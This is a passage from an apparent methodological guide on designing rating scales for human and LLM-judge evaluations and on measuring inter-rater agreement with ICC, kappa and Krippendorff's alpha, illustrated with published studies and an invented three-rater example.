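Li and colleagues tested whether the numbers at the ends of a scale affect agreement between people and LLM judges. They took 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, which covered the similarity of two sentences, toxic language, moral choices, truthful answers, summaries, and answers to general requests (MT-Bench). Twelve students and six LLM judges each scored every item from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. The students used the three scales in random order, with about a week or more between sessions on the same benchmark to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

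The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores. They calculated it for the students' average, the LLM judges' average, and the agreement between the two.

| Scale | Student panel | LLM panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.957 | 0.944 | 0.853 |
| 0–10 | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.805 |
| 0–100 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.840 |

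The student figures are high partly because each score is an average over 12 people. The implied reliability of a single student's ratings is about 0.65 on the 0–5 scale, 0.57 on the 0–10 scale and 0.63 on the 0–100 scale.

Li and colleagues conclude that people and LLM judges agree better on a scale from 0 to 5 than on one from 0 to 10 or 0 to 100. Raters could use fractions on all three scales, so a student who wanted to give 7 out of 10 could give 3.5 out of 5 or 70 out of 100. The study therefore varied the numeric range but not the number of categories, and its result doesn't show how many points a scale should have. The lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is also small, and it's hard to explain why 0–10 should do worse than both a shorter and a longer range.

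The results for single benchmarks are less tidy:

| Agreement between panels | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Toxic language | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| Summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthful answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

On the 0–5 scale, pooled agreement is 0.853, but agreement is below 0.6 on three benchmarks. The intraclass correlation rises when items differ more from one another, and a pool of six unlike tasks contains large differences between tasks that are easy to reproduce. An LLM judge can therefore raise the pooled correlation by scoring one kind of task higher than another, as people do, even if it can't tell a good summary from a mediocre one.

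The LLM judges also disagreed among themselves on the weak benchmarks. On the 0–5 scale, their panel's reliability was 0.573 for summaries and 0.632 for MT-Bench, compared with 0.930 and 0.899 for the students. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench, the benchmark most like ordinary ratings of a chatbot's responses. The study had only 25 items per benchmark, too few to justify choosing a scale based on these differences, but it does give developers a reason to report agreement separately for each kind of task.

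### Wording the points

Designers can describe every point on a scale or only the two ends. Describing only the ends takes less work and may encourage raters to treat the steps between as equal. But raters must then decide for themselves what the middle points mean, and most cut-offs lie there. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) cites earlier research in which scales with a label on every point were more reliable than those with labels only at the ends.

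Labels help little if they are as vague as the numbers. For MT-Bench, Li and colleagues divided the 0–5 scale into five bands from "Poor" to "Excellent". The table compares those labels with an invented helpfulness scale whose points describe things a rater can look for.

| Score | Vague version | Version with observable features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | The response does nothing that the user asked for. |
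| 2 | Below average | It does something the user asked for, but the main request remains unanswered or has a wrong answer. |
| 3 | Average | It answers the main request correctly, but the user must fix an error elsewhere or add something missing before using it. |
| 4 | Good | The user could use it as it is, but the rater can point to a fault, such as repetition or an awkward order. |
| 5 | Excellent | The user could use it as it is, and the rater can't point to anything to fix, add or remove. |

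The label "average" is a particular problem because raters have to decide what to compare the response with. A rater who has spent the morning on responses from a strong model may give "below average" to one they would have considered good the week before. If the scale instead defines a 3 as a response that the user would have to fix or add to, the rater must be able to name the change needed, and a second rater can check it.

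In the second version, a cut-off of "4 or more" also clearly means that the user could use the response without repairing it. The steps between ratings still aren't equal, and raters still need examples because they will disagree about whether a missing caveat is an error or a matter of taste.

Vague wording often leads raters to score the same responses at different levels. One rater's scores may centre on 3 and another's on 4, although both rank the responses in much the same order. The same pattern appears when one rater is harsher than the other, so the designer has to ask the raters what they meant by each score to find out whether the wording is the cause.

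### Whether to include a midpoint

A scale with an odd number of points has a midpoint, which lets raters record that a response is neither good nor bad. In the University at Buffalo's *Strongly agree* (2019), the psychologist Simms says that respondents who are unsure, indifferent or lazy also pick the midpoint, which adds noise. Simms therefore prefers an even number of points.

The table of six responses contains four 4s, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Ann gave a 4 to R6, the worst response, while Ben gave 4s to R2 and R3, two of the best. The midpoint can mean different things to the three raters even if none of them was lazy.

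Removing the midpoint makes raters lean one way, which is convenient for a designer who wants two classes. But undecided raters still have no reason to choose either side, so some of the resulting labels may be close to random. Another solution is to describe the midpoint, as in the helpfulness scale above, and add a separate option for "I can't judge this". Kirk and colleagues offered "N/A" when people rated particular qualities of a response.

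A large share of ratings at the midpoint may reflect responses of middling quality. If those ratings come mostly from a few raters, or from responses that took specialist knowledge to judge, raters are probably choosing the midpoint to avoid making a judgment.

### Sliders and hidden numbers

Kirk and colleagues used a slider to collect ratings for PRISM, a dataset of 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. A participant wrote an opening message, received responses from up to four models, and placed each response on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the participant the number. The model whose response scored highest continued the conversation, and the participant rated two new responses from it at every later turn. *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study of personalized models, builds on the same ratings.

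The researchers chose a slider partly because it lets people express how strongly they prefer a response. They acknowledge that using a slider takes more thought than choosing between responses, which makes a person's scores noisier.

Simms doubts that people can use so much precision. Kirk and colleagues partly allowed for this when they used PRISM's scores to rank models. They applied a tie margin of 5 points, so a difference such as 71 against 73 didn't count as a preference.

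Buttons work well when each point on the scale has a description, because the description can appear on the button. A slider is better suited to tasks where the points are undefined and small differences matter. Designers who use a slider should check for a spike in ratings at the handle's starting position, which may come from raters who never moved it.

Kirk and colleagues hid the number from raters so that they wouldn't remember giving the last response 80 and work from there. Numbers can also change what the words on a scale mean, as Schwarz and colleagues showed in a survey of 1,032 German adults. Respondents rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The points were numbered from 0 to 10 for some respondents and from −5 to +5 for others. On the first version, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% on the second.

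Schwarz and colleagues explain that a 0 at the bottom of a scale suggests the absence of success, whereas a −5 suggests failure. In another experiment, students read about a person who had rated their satisfaction with their health at the second-lowest point of such a scale. The students estimated that the person had seen a doctor 2.2 times in the past month if that point was labelled −4, but only 1.0 times if it was labelled 1. A helpfulness scale from −2 to +2 could similarly lead raters to reserve the lower half for harmful responses, and a cut-off at the midpoint would then accept many useless ones.

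But hiding the numbers from raters makes a cut-off harder to interpret. If a developer counts PRISM responses scored 70 or more as positive, the cut-off is a point on an unlabelled line, and participants didn't know where that point was.

### Responses alone or together

A context effect occurs when a response's score depends on the responses the rater saw before it or beside it. For example, a mediocre response tends to look worse after an excellent one. But context can help a rater who has no settled standard. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, give the example of rating how conservative or liberal a tweet is on a scale from 1 to 100, which few people could do consistently without seeing other tweets.

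One study compared scoring items one at a time with showing raters five items together to rank and score. On several tasks, two ratings per item with the five-item method were about as accurate as three with single-item scoring. Showing items together does not account for all of this saving, because the study's software also sent the most uncertain items back for more ratings and grouped items with similar scores.

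The calculation itself adds little. The software describes each item with two numbers, α and β. A score s, converted to lie between 0 and 1, adds s to α and 1 − s to β, and the item's estimated score is

(α − 1) / (α + β − 2).

If α and β both start at 1, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 raise them to 2.4 and 1.6. The estimate is then 1.4/2 = 0.7, the ordinary average of the two scores. The advantage must therefore come from which items raters see and which items are shown together.

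Showing responses together is a problem when the scores will become positive and negative labels, because raters may give the best of four bad responses a high score simply for standing out. Crowd workers in the study by Bansal and colleagues often favoured one response when they scored two together and the other when they scored them separately. In PRISM, people first scored responses from several models together and later scored two responses from one model together. Kirk and colleagues report that the later scores were closer together.

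Raters remember what they have just read, so context can affect their ratings even when they see responses one at a time. Suppose that any response loses half a point when it comes straight after R1, the best of the six. If Ann, Ben and Cy all see R1 and then R4, R4's average falls from 4.33 to 3.83, below a cut-off of 4. The raters still agree as well as before, so measuring their agreement wouldn't reveal the problem. If each rater sees the responses in a different random order, R4 follows R1 only one time in six, and its expected average is 4.25.

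A rater's score for a response can depend on the response they rated just before it. Showing the responses in random order spreads this context effect over all of them and turns a consistent error into noise, which more raters can reduce. Random order also makes the effect measurable, because without it each rater's average score after a strong response should be close to their average after a weak one. A clear gap between the two is a context effect.

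### Scores that crowd at the ends

Sharma, Vats and colleagues (*IntelliAsk*, 2026) wanted to train a language model to ask the kind of questions a good reviewer asks about a scientific paper. In a pilot, they scored questions from 1 to 5 on effort (whether the question takes thought to answer), evidence (whether it cites specific content) and grounding (whether it could apply only to that paper). After a quarter of the work, over 85% of the scores were 1s or 5s. The team then switched to a yes-or-no verdict on each quality.

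Scores can crowd at both ends of the scale because the quality is close to all-or-nothing. The question "What if we increase the depth of the neural network?" fits almost any paper on neural networks, so giving it a 2 or a 3 for grounding would add little information over a 1. Scores can also crowd at the ends because raters don't know what the middle points are for or prefer extreme scores by habit. A second rater can help separate these explanations. If both raters give 1s to the same items and 5s to the same items, the quality probably has two levels. If one rater often gives a 5 where the other gives a 1, the quality needs a clearer definition, and reducing the number of points on the scale won't resolve the disagreement.

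Sharma and colleagues rated the questions themselves, so they presumably understood their own criteria. They lost little by switching because they rarely used the middle of the scale. Adding up the three verdicts also gave each question a total from 0 to 3, which restored some of the detail.

A ceiling effect is crowding at the top of the scale only. Ann gave both R1 and R2 a 7, while Ben and Cy each scored R1 higher than R2. Ann may also have preferred R1, but she could not score it above 7. Customer ratings show the same problem. *Two is better than one* (Shan, Sun and Wang, 2026) cites a figure of 74% for the share of Airbnb reviews that give five stars.

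Crowding can also make an LLM judge look better than it is. In the study by Li and colleagues, the average gap between the LLM panel's scores and the students' scores on the 0–5 scale was 8.5% of the range for MT-Bench and 13.0% for toxic language. By that measure, the LLM panel did better on MT-Bench, but its agreement with the students was only 0.517 there, compared with 0.862 for toxic language. The gap can stay small when all the responses get similar scores, even if the judge can't tell which are better.

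A longer scale sometimes reduces bunching at the top. *Rating scales can influence results*, an article in the market-research magazine Quirk's, describes a survey in which people chose the top two categories less often on a 10-point scale than on a 7-point one. A stricter description of the top point addresses the problem more directly. The designer should also check whether the ratings were high because the items were good. In PRISM, scores for particular qualities bunched towards 100, but people rated those qualities only for the model they had already rated highest.

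### Yes-or-no questions

On a two-point scale, the wording of the question determines how good an item must be to get a "yes". Shan and colleagues compare "did you have a positive experience?" with "was your experience the best you have ever had?". The first question gets more yeses and separates poor experiences from decent ones, while the second separates the best from the rest. Their study of online platforms is mathematical and includes no new ratings, but the argument applies to any items that several people judge.

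They ask how to word the questions so that the number of yeses ranks items as accurately as possible. Their answer is to give different raters different questions. In the ideal case, each rater says yes to everything above a certain level of quality, and k raters have levels spaced evenly through the items. Three raters would say yes to the top 75%, the top 50% and the top 25%. The number of yeses then sorts the items into four equal groups, and the only pairs it can't order are those within a group. The accuracy is

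1 − 1/(k + 1),

or 0.75 for three raters, where 1 means that every pair is in the right order. If all three raters shared the middle level, the items would fall into only two groups and the accuracy would be 0.5, however many raters took part.

Real raters don't apply a level so exactly, but varying the questions still helps. Suppose an item has a 30% chance of a yes from each of two raters. If one rater gets a more lenient question and the other a stricter one, the chances might become 60% and 0%. The expected number of yeses is still 0.6, but the variance in the number of yeses falls from 0.42 to 0.24.

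Ann, Ben and Cy produce a similar benefit by accident. If a rating of 5 or more counts as a yes, R1 gets three yeses, R2 and R3 get two each, R4 and R5 get one each, and R6 gets none. This orders 13 of the 15 pairs. If all three raters had applied Cy's standard, R1, R2 and R3 would each have got three yeses and the others none, ordering only nine pairs. Differences in severity can therefore improve a ranking, provided that every rater judges every response.

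Giving raters different questions would be a mistake when deciding which responses are positive, because the raters would be using different definitions of "good". A developer who needs both labels and a ranking can ask every rater the question that defines the label, such as "Could the user use this response as it is?" The developer can then ask some of the raters a stricter question about the responses that pass.

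## Measuring agreement and deciding how many raters are needed

Clear instructions help only if raters apply them in the same way. To check this, a developer has at least two people score the same responses and summarizes their agreement in a coefficient. Different coefficients can give very different impressions of the same scores. Ann's and Ben's scores, for example, have a correlation of 0.95, which looks excellent, and a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.27, which looks poor. Both figures are correct, but the two coefficients count different things as disagreement.

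### Percentage agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same score. Ann and Cy match on one response out of six, and Ben matches neither of them on any. Researchers often also report the share of responses on which the two scores differ by at most one point, which is three out of six for Ann and Cy and four out of six for Ben and Cy.

Exact agreement counts a 4 and a 5 as a mismatch, the same as a 1 and a 7, so it makes long scales look unreliable. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of language models' grammar and translation, pairs of human raters gave the same score only 46% to 53% of the time. But 78% to 82% of their scores were within one point of each other, and Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.67 and 0.72.

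Counting scores within one point of each other as agreement can overstate how well raters agree. On a five-point scale, two people who choose scores at random will be within a point of each other 52% of the time. If both give almost only 4s and 5s, their agreement rate will be close to 100%, even if they never agree on which responses deserve a 5.

### Kappa and its weights

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance by asking how much two raters would disagree if each kept their usual mix of scores but handed them out without looking at the responses:

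κ = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. Unweighted kappa counts every difference in score equally, while weighted versions count larger differences more. A three-point difference counts three times as much as a one-point difference under linear weights, which grow with the distance between the scores, and nine times as much under quadratic weights, which grow with its square.

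Ann's scores are above Ben's by 2, 3, 2, 3, 3 and 3 points. The squares of these differences add up to 44, an average of 7.33. To find the disagreement expected by chance, pair each of Ann's six scores with each of Ben's. The squared differences of these 36 pairs add up to 362, an average of 10.06. So

κ = 1 − 7.33/10.06 = 0.27.

Almost all of this disagreement comes from a difference in severity. Ann's average is 2.67 points above Ben's, and 2.67² is 7.11, which leaves only 0.22 for all other differences. If Ben's scores all rose by 2.67 points, kappa would be 0.92. The correlation would stay at 0.95, because adding a constant to one rater's scores doesn't change it.

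The weights matter too:

| Measure for Ann and Ben | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
| Agreement within one point | 0% |
| Unweighted kappa | −0.09 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.02 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.27 |
| Correlation | 0.95 |

Real data show smaller differences of the same kind. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two experts scored five exercise programmes on four criteria. They gave the same score 65% of the time and were within a point 95% of the time. Kappa was 0.69 with linear weights and 0.83 with quadratic weights. The quadratic figure is higher because only one disagreement was larger than a point, and quadratic weights penalise small disagreements lightly. A kappa is therefore hard to interpret unless the report names its weights.

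Fleiss' kappa extends unweighted kappa to more than two raters, so it ignores the order of the points on a scale. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) had people try to make a language model say harmful things and rate their own success from 0 to 4. Three reviewers then rated 1,000 of the conversations on the same scale. Fleiss' kappa for the four ratings of each conversation was 0.32, but this statistic treats a 3 and a 4 as just as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4.

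When the researchers counted a 3 or a 4 as success and anything lower as failure, kappa rose to 0.49, and it reached 0.55 when they also excluded the attackers' ratings of their own work. Converting the ratings to two categories raised kappa because disagreements that don't cross the cut-off no longer counted, not because the reviewers were more careful. This binary kappa is more relevant for an evaluation set with yes-or-no labels, but neither figure is comparable with a weighted kappa from another dataset.

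### When nearly all the scores fall in one category

Kappa can be low even when raters agree on almost everything. Shahabi, Roshandel and colleagues (2026), in *SimInter*, asked three raters whether interviews supported each of 105 claims about simulated film viewers. With the answers reduced to yes or no, two of the raters agreed on 93.3% of the claims, yet their kappa was 0.20.

The published percentages imply that one of them rejected seven claims and the other rejected two. Both accepted nearly every claim, so they would have agreed about 91.7% of the time by chance, and their actual agreement was only slightly higher. Shahabi and colleagues attribute the low kappa to this imbalance. They also report Gwet's AC1, which assumes much less chance agreement when one category dominates. AC1 was 0.89 for the three raters together.

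The low kappa reflects real disagreement about which claims to reject. Of the eight claims that at least one of the two raters rejected, both rejected only one. Only their positive labels were dependable, which is a serious problem for a developer who needs negative examples. The counts show this clearly, so a report should include how many items each rater rejected and how many both rejected.

The same thing can happen with scores. *TripleGrader* (Lamichhane and Yue, 2026) gives an invented example in which three raters use a scale from 0 to 10 to grade four facts extracted from a text. Their grades are within a point of one another on three facts, but on the fourth, one rater gives a 3 and another a 10. A version of weighted kappa for several raters is −0.32. Eleven of the twelve grades lie between 7 and 10, so the disagreement expected by chance is small, and the single dispute outweighs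 the agreement on the other three facts. With so few items, it makes sense to look at the disputed fact and ignore the coefficient.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Krippendorff's alpha has the same form as kappa, one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but it works for any number of raters and allows some of them to skip items. It therefore suits crowdsourced data, where each person usually scores only some of the items. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two scores. Nominal alpha counts all differences equally, ordinal alpha uses the order of the scores, and interval alpha uses squared differences, like quadratic weighted kappa.

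In the table, three raters score each of six responses, which gives three pairs of scores per response and 18 in total. The average squared difference within these pairs is 3.89. Chance disagreement is the average squared difference between all possible pairs of the 18 scores, regardless of rater or response, which is 5.71. Interval alpha is 1 − 3.89/5.71, or 0.32. Subtracting each rater's shift from their scores raises it to 0.90, so differences in severity lower alpha, as they do kappa.

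Alpha can depend more on the choice of distance and what the labels refer to than on the raters. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had people score two written responses on a slider and then choose A, B or a tie. Alpha was 0.228 for the slider scores. For the choices, it was 0.217 when the researchers treated them as ordered and 0.031 when they treated them as unordered labels. In the last calculation, A meant whichever response came first, and the order varied between participants, so two people who preferred the same response could count as disagreeing.

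### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the coefficient closest to the definition of reliability as a share of variation. Liljequist and colleagues describe it as the variance of interest divided by the sum of that variance and the unwanted variance. What counts as unwanted depends on whether the user cares about consistency or absolute agreement.

The calculation for Ann, Ben and Cy starts with three quantities called mean squares:

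- For responses, square the distance of each response's average from 4.5 and add up the results, which gives 8.39. Multiply by the three raters and divide by 5, one less than the number of responses, to get 5.03.
- For raters, do the same with the shifts of +1.33, −1.33 and 0. The squares add up to 3.56. Multiply by the six responses and divide by 2 to get 10.67.
- For leftover error, add up the squares of the 18 leftover errors, which gives 2.0. Divide by 5 × 2 = 10 to get 0.20.

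The first two mean squares also contain some leftover error, so the next step takes it out. The variance between responses is (5.03 − 0.20)/3 = 1.61, the variance between raters is (10.67 − 0.20)/6 = 1.74, and the leftover variance is 0.20. The two coefficients are then

consistency = 1.61 / (1.61 + 0.20) = 0.89

absolute agreement = 1.61 / (1.61 + 1.74 + 0.20) = 0.45.

The only difference is whether the variance between raters counts as error. Published formulas often use the mean squares directly instead of the variances, but they give the same results. *pECGreview* uses this form in a study of how well people read children's ECGs.

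A consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC is a sign of systematic differences between raters, and Liljequist and colleagues recommend reporting both when this happens. Here the three raters can tell good responses from bad ones, but they don't mean the same thing by a 5. Training them on shared examples or correcting their scores for severity could remove most of the problem, but asking them to concentrate harder would achieve little. If both coefficients had been low, the more likely causes would have been careless rating, real differences of taste, or responses too similar to tell apart.

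*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, a study of how people rate qualities such as attractiveness, notes that consistency is enough for ranking faces and picking the highest and lowest, but that choosing those above a preset score requires absolute agreement. An evaluation set with a fixed cut-off therefore requires absolute agreement.

Cronbach's alpha, a common statistic in psychology, measures only the consistency of an average. It is 0.96 for the three raters' averages, three times Krippendorff's alpha for the same table. A reader who confuses the two will think the raters are interchangeable.

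When different people score different responses, rater severity can't be separated from leftover error, so researchers use a one-way ICC, which counts both as error. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) cites a 1973 proof that weighted kappa with quadratic weights is equivalent to an ICC. In the table, the kappas for the three pairs of raters are 0.27, 0.48 and 0.61. Their average is 0.455, and the ICC for absolute agreement is 0.453.

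An ICC depends on the items as well as the raters, as the pooled results of Li, Zhao and colleagues showed. It can also fall even when raters disagree no more than before. This happened in a follow-up by Broukhim and colleagues, in which participants heard both the earlier conversation and the responses in one voice. The single-rater ICC was 0.032, compared with 0.173 when other participants read the conversation and heard the responses to the same prompts.

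The variance between raters fell from 163.5 to 119.2 and the residual variance from 356.8 to 244.6. The variance between responses fell proportionally much more, from 108.6 to 11.9, because ten of the 22 raters gave nearly everything a similar score. Looking only at the ICC would suggest that the raters had conflicting opinions, but it is more likely that some had stopped paying attention.

Small samples also make ICC estimates uncertain. The two physiotherapy experts had an ICC of 0.84, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.94.

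### How averaging raises reliability

Labels usually come from an average, which is more reliable than any one of the scores in it. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters from the reliability ρ of a single rater:

reliability of the average = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

For Ann, Ben and Cy, absolute agreement rises from 0.45 for one rater to 3 × 0.453 / (1 + 2 × 0.453), or 0.71, for the average of three. The formula works because averaging leaves the differences between responses intact while dividing the variance of the errors by k. Turned round, it gives the number of raters needed for a target reliability R:

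k = R(1 − ρ) / (ρ(1 − R)).

The table below rounds the results up to whole raters.

| Reliability of one rater | Raters for 0.75 | Raters for 0.80 | Raters for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 12 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.30 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| 0.40 | 5 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

With an absolute agreement of 0.45, the average score from raters like Ann, Ben and Cy would reach a reliability of 0.80 with five raters and 0.90 with eleven. Correcting for severity may be a better use of the money than hiring more raters. One such rater, perfectly corrected for severity, would have a reliability of 0.89, about the same as the average of ten uncorrected raters. Real corrections are imperfect, but they can cost much less than additional ratings when severity is the main source of error.

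The formula has predicted reliability well in tests. Wong and Paritosh twice collected new ratings for WordSim-353, a set of 353 word pairs rated for similarity. Each time, they gathered 13 ratings per pair. A single rating had a reliability of 0.574, and the average of 13 had a reliability of 0.940. Predictions made from only two ratings per pair closely matched the measured values for up to 13 ratings.

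*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) provides a larger test, in which 80 trained raters scored 140 speech samples from language learners. A single rater's reliability for fluency was 0.371, from which the formula predicts 0.979 for the average of 80 raters. The study reports values between 0.976 and 0.980 for its ten criteria.

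The formula and the tests assume that additional raters are as good as the existing ones and make independent errors. An error that all raters share, such as accepting a summary because it is mostly right, doesn't average out. Lamichhane and Yue make a similar point about raters who misread a guideline in the same way. High reliability means that another panel from the same pool would give similar scores, but those scores may still be wrong.

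### Choosing the number in advance

A developer can score a small batch, estimate ρ and calculate k before paying for the full collection. *PainterBench* (2026), which compares drawings made by language models, did this with a pilot of 30 drawings and a target of 0.75. By this estimate, each drawing needed 12 ratings for creativity and 8 for how recognizable the subject was, so the researchers collected 12 for both.

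They based these numbers on cautious bounds for ρ. At the best estimate, 12 ratings would bring creativity to about 0.84, well above the target. The caution was reasonable, since 30 drawings are too few to estimate ρ very precisely and a shortage of ratings is hard to fix later.

*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to collecting ratings of words, reports that different people's Likert ratings usually correlate at 0.2 or more, and that 10 to 20 raters are enough for a reliability of 0.80 in most cases. *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of semantic ratings, estimates that a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item out of context and 25 to 29 in context.

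Sometimes adding raters doesn't improve reliability enough. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), ten linguists rated the naturalness of sentences in Kanuri, a West African language, from 1 to 7. Five or six linguists were enough for an ICC of 0.5 on sentences written by two Claude models. For sentences by two OpenAI models, the ICC stayed below 0.5 however many raters and sentences the researchers included. In such a case, asking the raters how they understood the question, or checking whether the sentences differed in quality at all, makes more sense than recruiting more raters.

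The reliability of the ratings also limits how well an LLM judge can appear to do. Even a judge that gave every response its true score would correlate with the raters' average only at the square root of that average's reliability. With a reliability of 0.80, the maximum correlation is 0.89. With fluency scores from a single rater in the speech study, whose reliability was 0.371, it is about 0.61. A correlation of 0.6 would therefore be nearly perfect against that single rater's scores but well below the maximum against ratings with a reliability of 0.80.

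### Ratings of text and speech

Broukhim and colleagues applied these methods to the kind of data developers use to train chatbots. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and made spoken versions of the responses. Of the 94 participants in the analysis, about half read the responses and the rest heard them. They scored both responses to a prompt on PRISM's slider from 1 to 100, then chose a winner or a tie.

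| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.241 | 0.312 |
| Average number of raters | 8.9 | 9.2 |
| Reliability of their average | 0.738 | 0.806 |
| Mean gap between scores when a rater chose a winner | 41.7 | 27.9 |
| Median gap | 34 | 20 |

The reliability of a single rater is low in both formats, and the difference between text and audio could be due to chance. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average score of three raters would have a reliability of 0.49 for text and 0.58 for audio, and four raters would raise these to 0.56 and 0.64. Text would need about 13 raters to reach 0.80, but the confidence interval for a single rater's reliability on text runs from 0.170 to 0.299, so the number needed could be anywhere from 10 to 20.

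The last two rows of the table show that when participants chose a winner, their scores for the two responses were usually much further apart in text than in audio. A rule that counts only gaps of 30 points or more as preferences would miss over half of the winners that listeners chose but fewer than half of those that readers chose. Broukhim and colleagues recommend setting a separate minimum gap for each format. They call the mean gap a decision threshold, which is a little misleading because the mean also grows when raters see larger differences in quality. In two subsets of 30 prompts, though, the difference between text and audio remained after they divided each gap by the rater's own spread of scores.

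Scores with a high ICC may still not reliably show which of two responses to a prompt is better. The ICC is calculated across all 200 responses, some of which were much better than others, but two responses to the same prompt can be close in quality. One rater agreed with the whole panel's choice of winner on only about 60% of prompts, even though guessing would match it on half and the rater's own score was included in the panel's average.

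This also makes one of the study's main results hard to interpret. Readers and listeners favoured the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. But when the researchers split the readers into two random halves on a subset of 30 prompts, the halves agreed only 54% of the time. Most of the disagreement between formats could therefore be noise rather than evidence that hearing a response changes people's preferences.

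### Better agreement through filtering

*HelpSteer2* shows how hard it can be to tell whether the rating has improved or the data only looks better. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored responses on five qualities from 0 to 4. Three raters scored each response at first, and two more were added if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Quadratic weighted kappa for helpfulness was 0.465 in the initial collection, 0.706 after a series of improvements and 0.791 in the final dataset.

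The rise to 0.706 had several causes. The team clarified how the guidelines applied to difficult cases, such as judging helpfulness when the prompt is unclear. It also kept only the three ratings that agreed most, and its contractor removed scores from raters it considered untrustworthy or who often disagreed with others. Clearer guidelines can help raters understand the task in the same way, but discarding ratings that disagree raises kappa even if their understanding doesn't improve. *HelpSteer2* reports only the combined effect of these changes, so we can't tell how much came from the guidelines.

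The further rise to 0.791 came from dropping the responses still in dispute. In total, the contractor and the researchers excluded about half of the ratings.

The HelpSteer2 raters also compared pairs of responses as well as scoring them, and these comparisons come close to isolating the effect of filtering. HelpSteer2-Preference reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw judgments of which response was better and by how much. With the same instructions, keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair and dropping the pairs still in dispute raised kappa to 0.843. Excluding pairs with no overall winner raised it to 0.878. The first filter alone added 0.354, more than the entire rise from 0.465 to 0.791 in HelpSteer2. The clearer guidelines may well have contributed to that rise, but filtering could have produced all of it.

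Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same filtering in *HelpSteer3-Preference* on over 40,000 comparisons, many of them made by specialists in science, programming or particular languages. They report a kappa of 0.890, which they attribute to strict recruitment, quality control and the removal of outliers. Such heavy filtering makes it hard to tell from this figure what the specialists contributed.

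In an extreme case, selecting labels that agree can make random labels look perfectly reliable. Suppose three raters label each response yes or no by tossing a coin, without reading it, and the developer keeps two labels that agree. At least two of the three labels always match, so kappa after filtering is exactly 1.

Filtering can still be worthwhile for training data, since an outlying score is often a mistake. Filtering an evaluation set may make a judge look better than it will in use, because the disputed responses are often the hard ones. A developer who filters should report agreement on the raw ratings. To check whether the remaining labels are reliable, they can ask new raters to score a sample of the responses that passed, then keep all of the new scores.

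HelpSteer2's kappa for coherence was still low, at 0.428, in the final dataset. Coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4 and varied about half as much as helpfulness scores, so raters had little difference between responses to agree on.

### Words such as "substantial"

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word. In the best-known scheme for kappa, Landis and Koch (1977) called values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but they admitted that the divisions were arbitrary. Researchers also use such words inconsistently. Wang and colleagues describe a kappa of 0.489 as moderate, while Ganguli and colleagues describe values from 0.32 to 0.55 as poor to fair.

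Researchers use competing schemes to interpret ICC values. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) uses one from 1994 in which 0.60 to 0.74 is good. Broukhim and colleagues use a stricter one from 2016, so they describe the reliability of the average of nine raters of text, 0.738, as only near good. For the same ratings, they call the reliability of a single rater, 0.241, poor. Wong and Paritosh recommend reporting both figures, because the single-rater figure describes the rating process and the average figure describes the data that people use. They leave open whether averages should have to meet a higher standard.

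Liljequist and colleagues say that whether an ICC is good enough should depend on what it is used for. For labels, it helps to express the error in points on the scale. In the invented example, the variance between raters and the leftover variance add up to 1.94, so the typical error is √1.94, or 1.4 points, for a single score and √(1.94/3), or 0.8 of a point, for the average of three raters. R2 averages 5.33, which makes it a positive example at a cut-off of 5, but three other raters from the same pool could easily have put it below 5. Even with eleven raters and a reliability of 0.90, the typical error would be 0.42 of a point, more than the 0.33 between R2 and the cut-off.

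## Calibrating raters and combining their scores

Severity causes most of the error in Ann's, Ben's and Cy's scores. A developer can reduce it by training raters, or estimate it from the ratings and remove it. Removing it reliably usually requires several raters to score some of the same responses, so the developer has to plan this overlap before collecting ratings.

### How raters differ

Raters differ in how much of the scale they use, as well as in severity. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call a preference for the middle of the scale centrality and a preference for the ends extremity. Suppose a fourth rater, Dan, gives R1, R2 and R3 a 5 and the other three responses a 4. Dan's average is 4.5, the same as Cy's, so a correction for severity would adjust their scores equally. But with a cut-off of 6, Cy's scores yield two positive examples and Dan's yield none. The painting experts also differed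 in how much of the scale they used.

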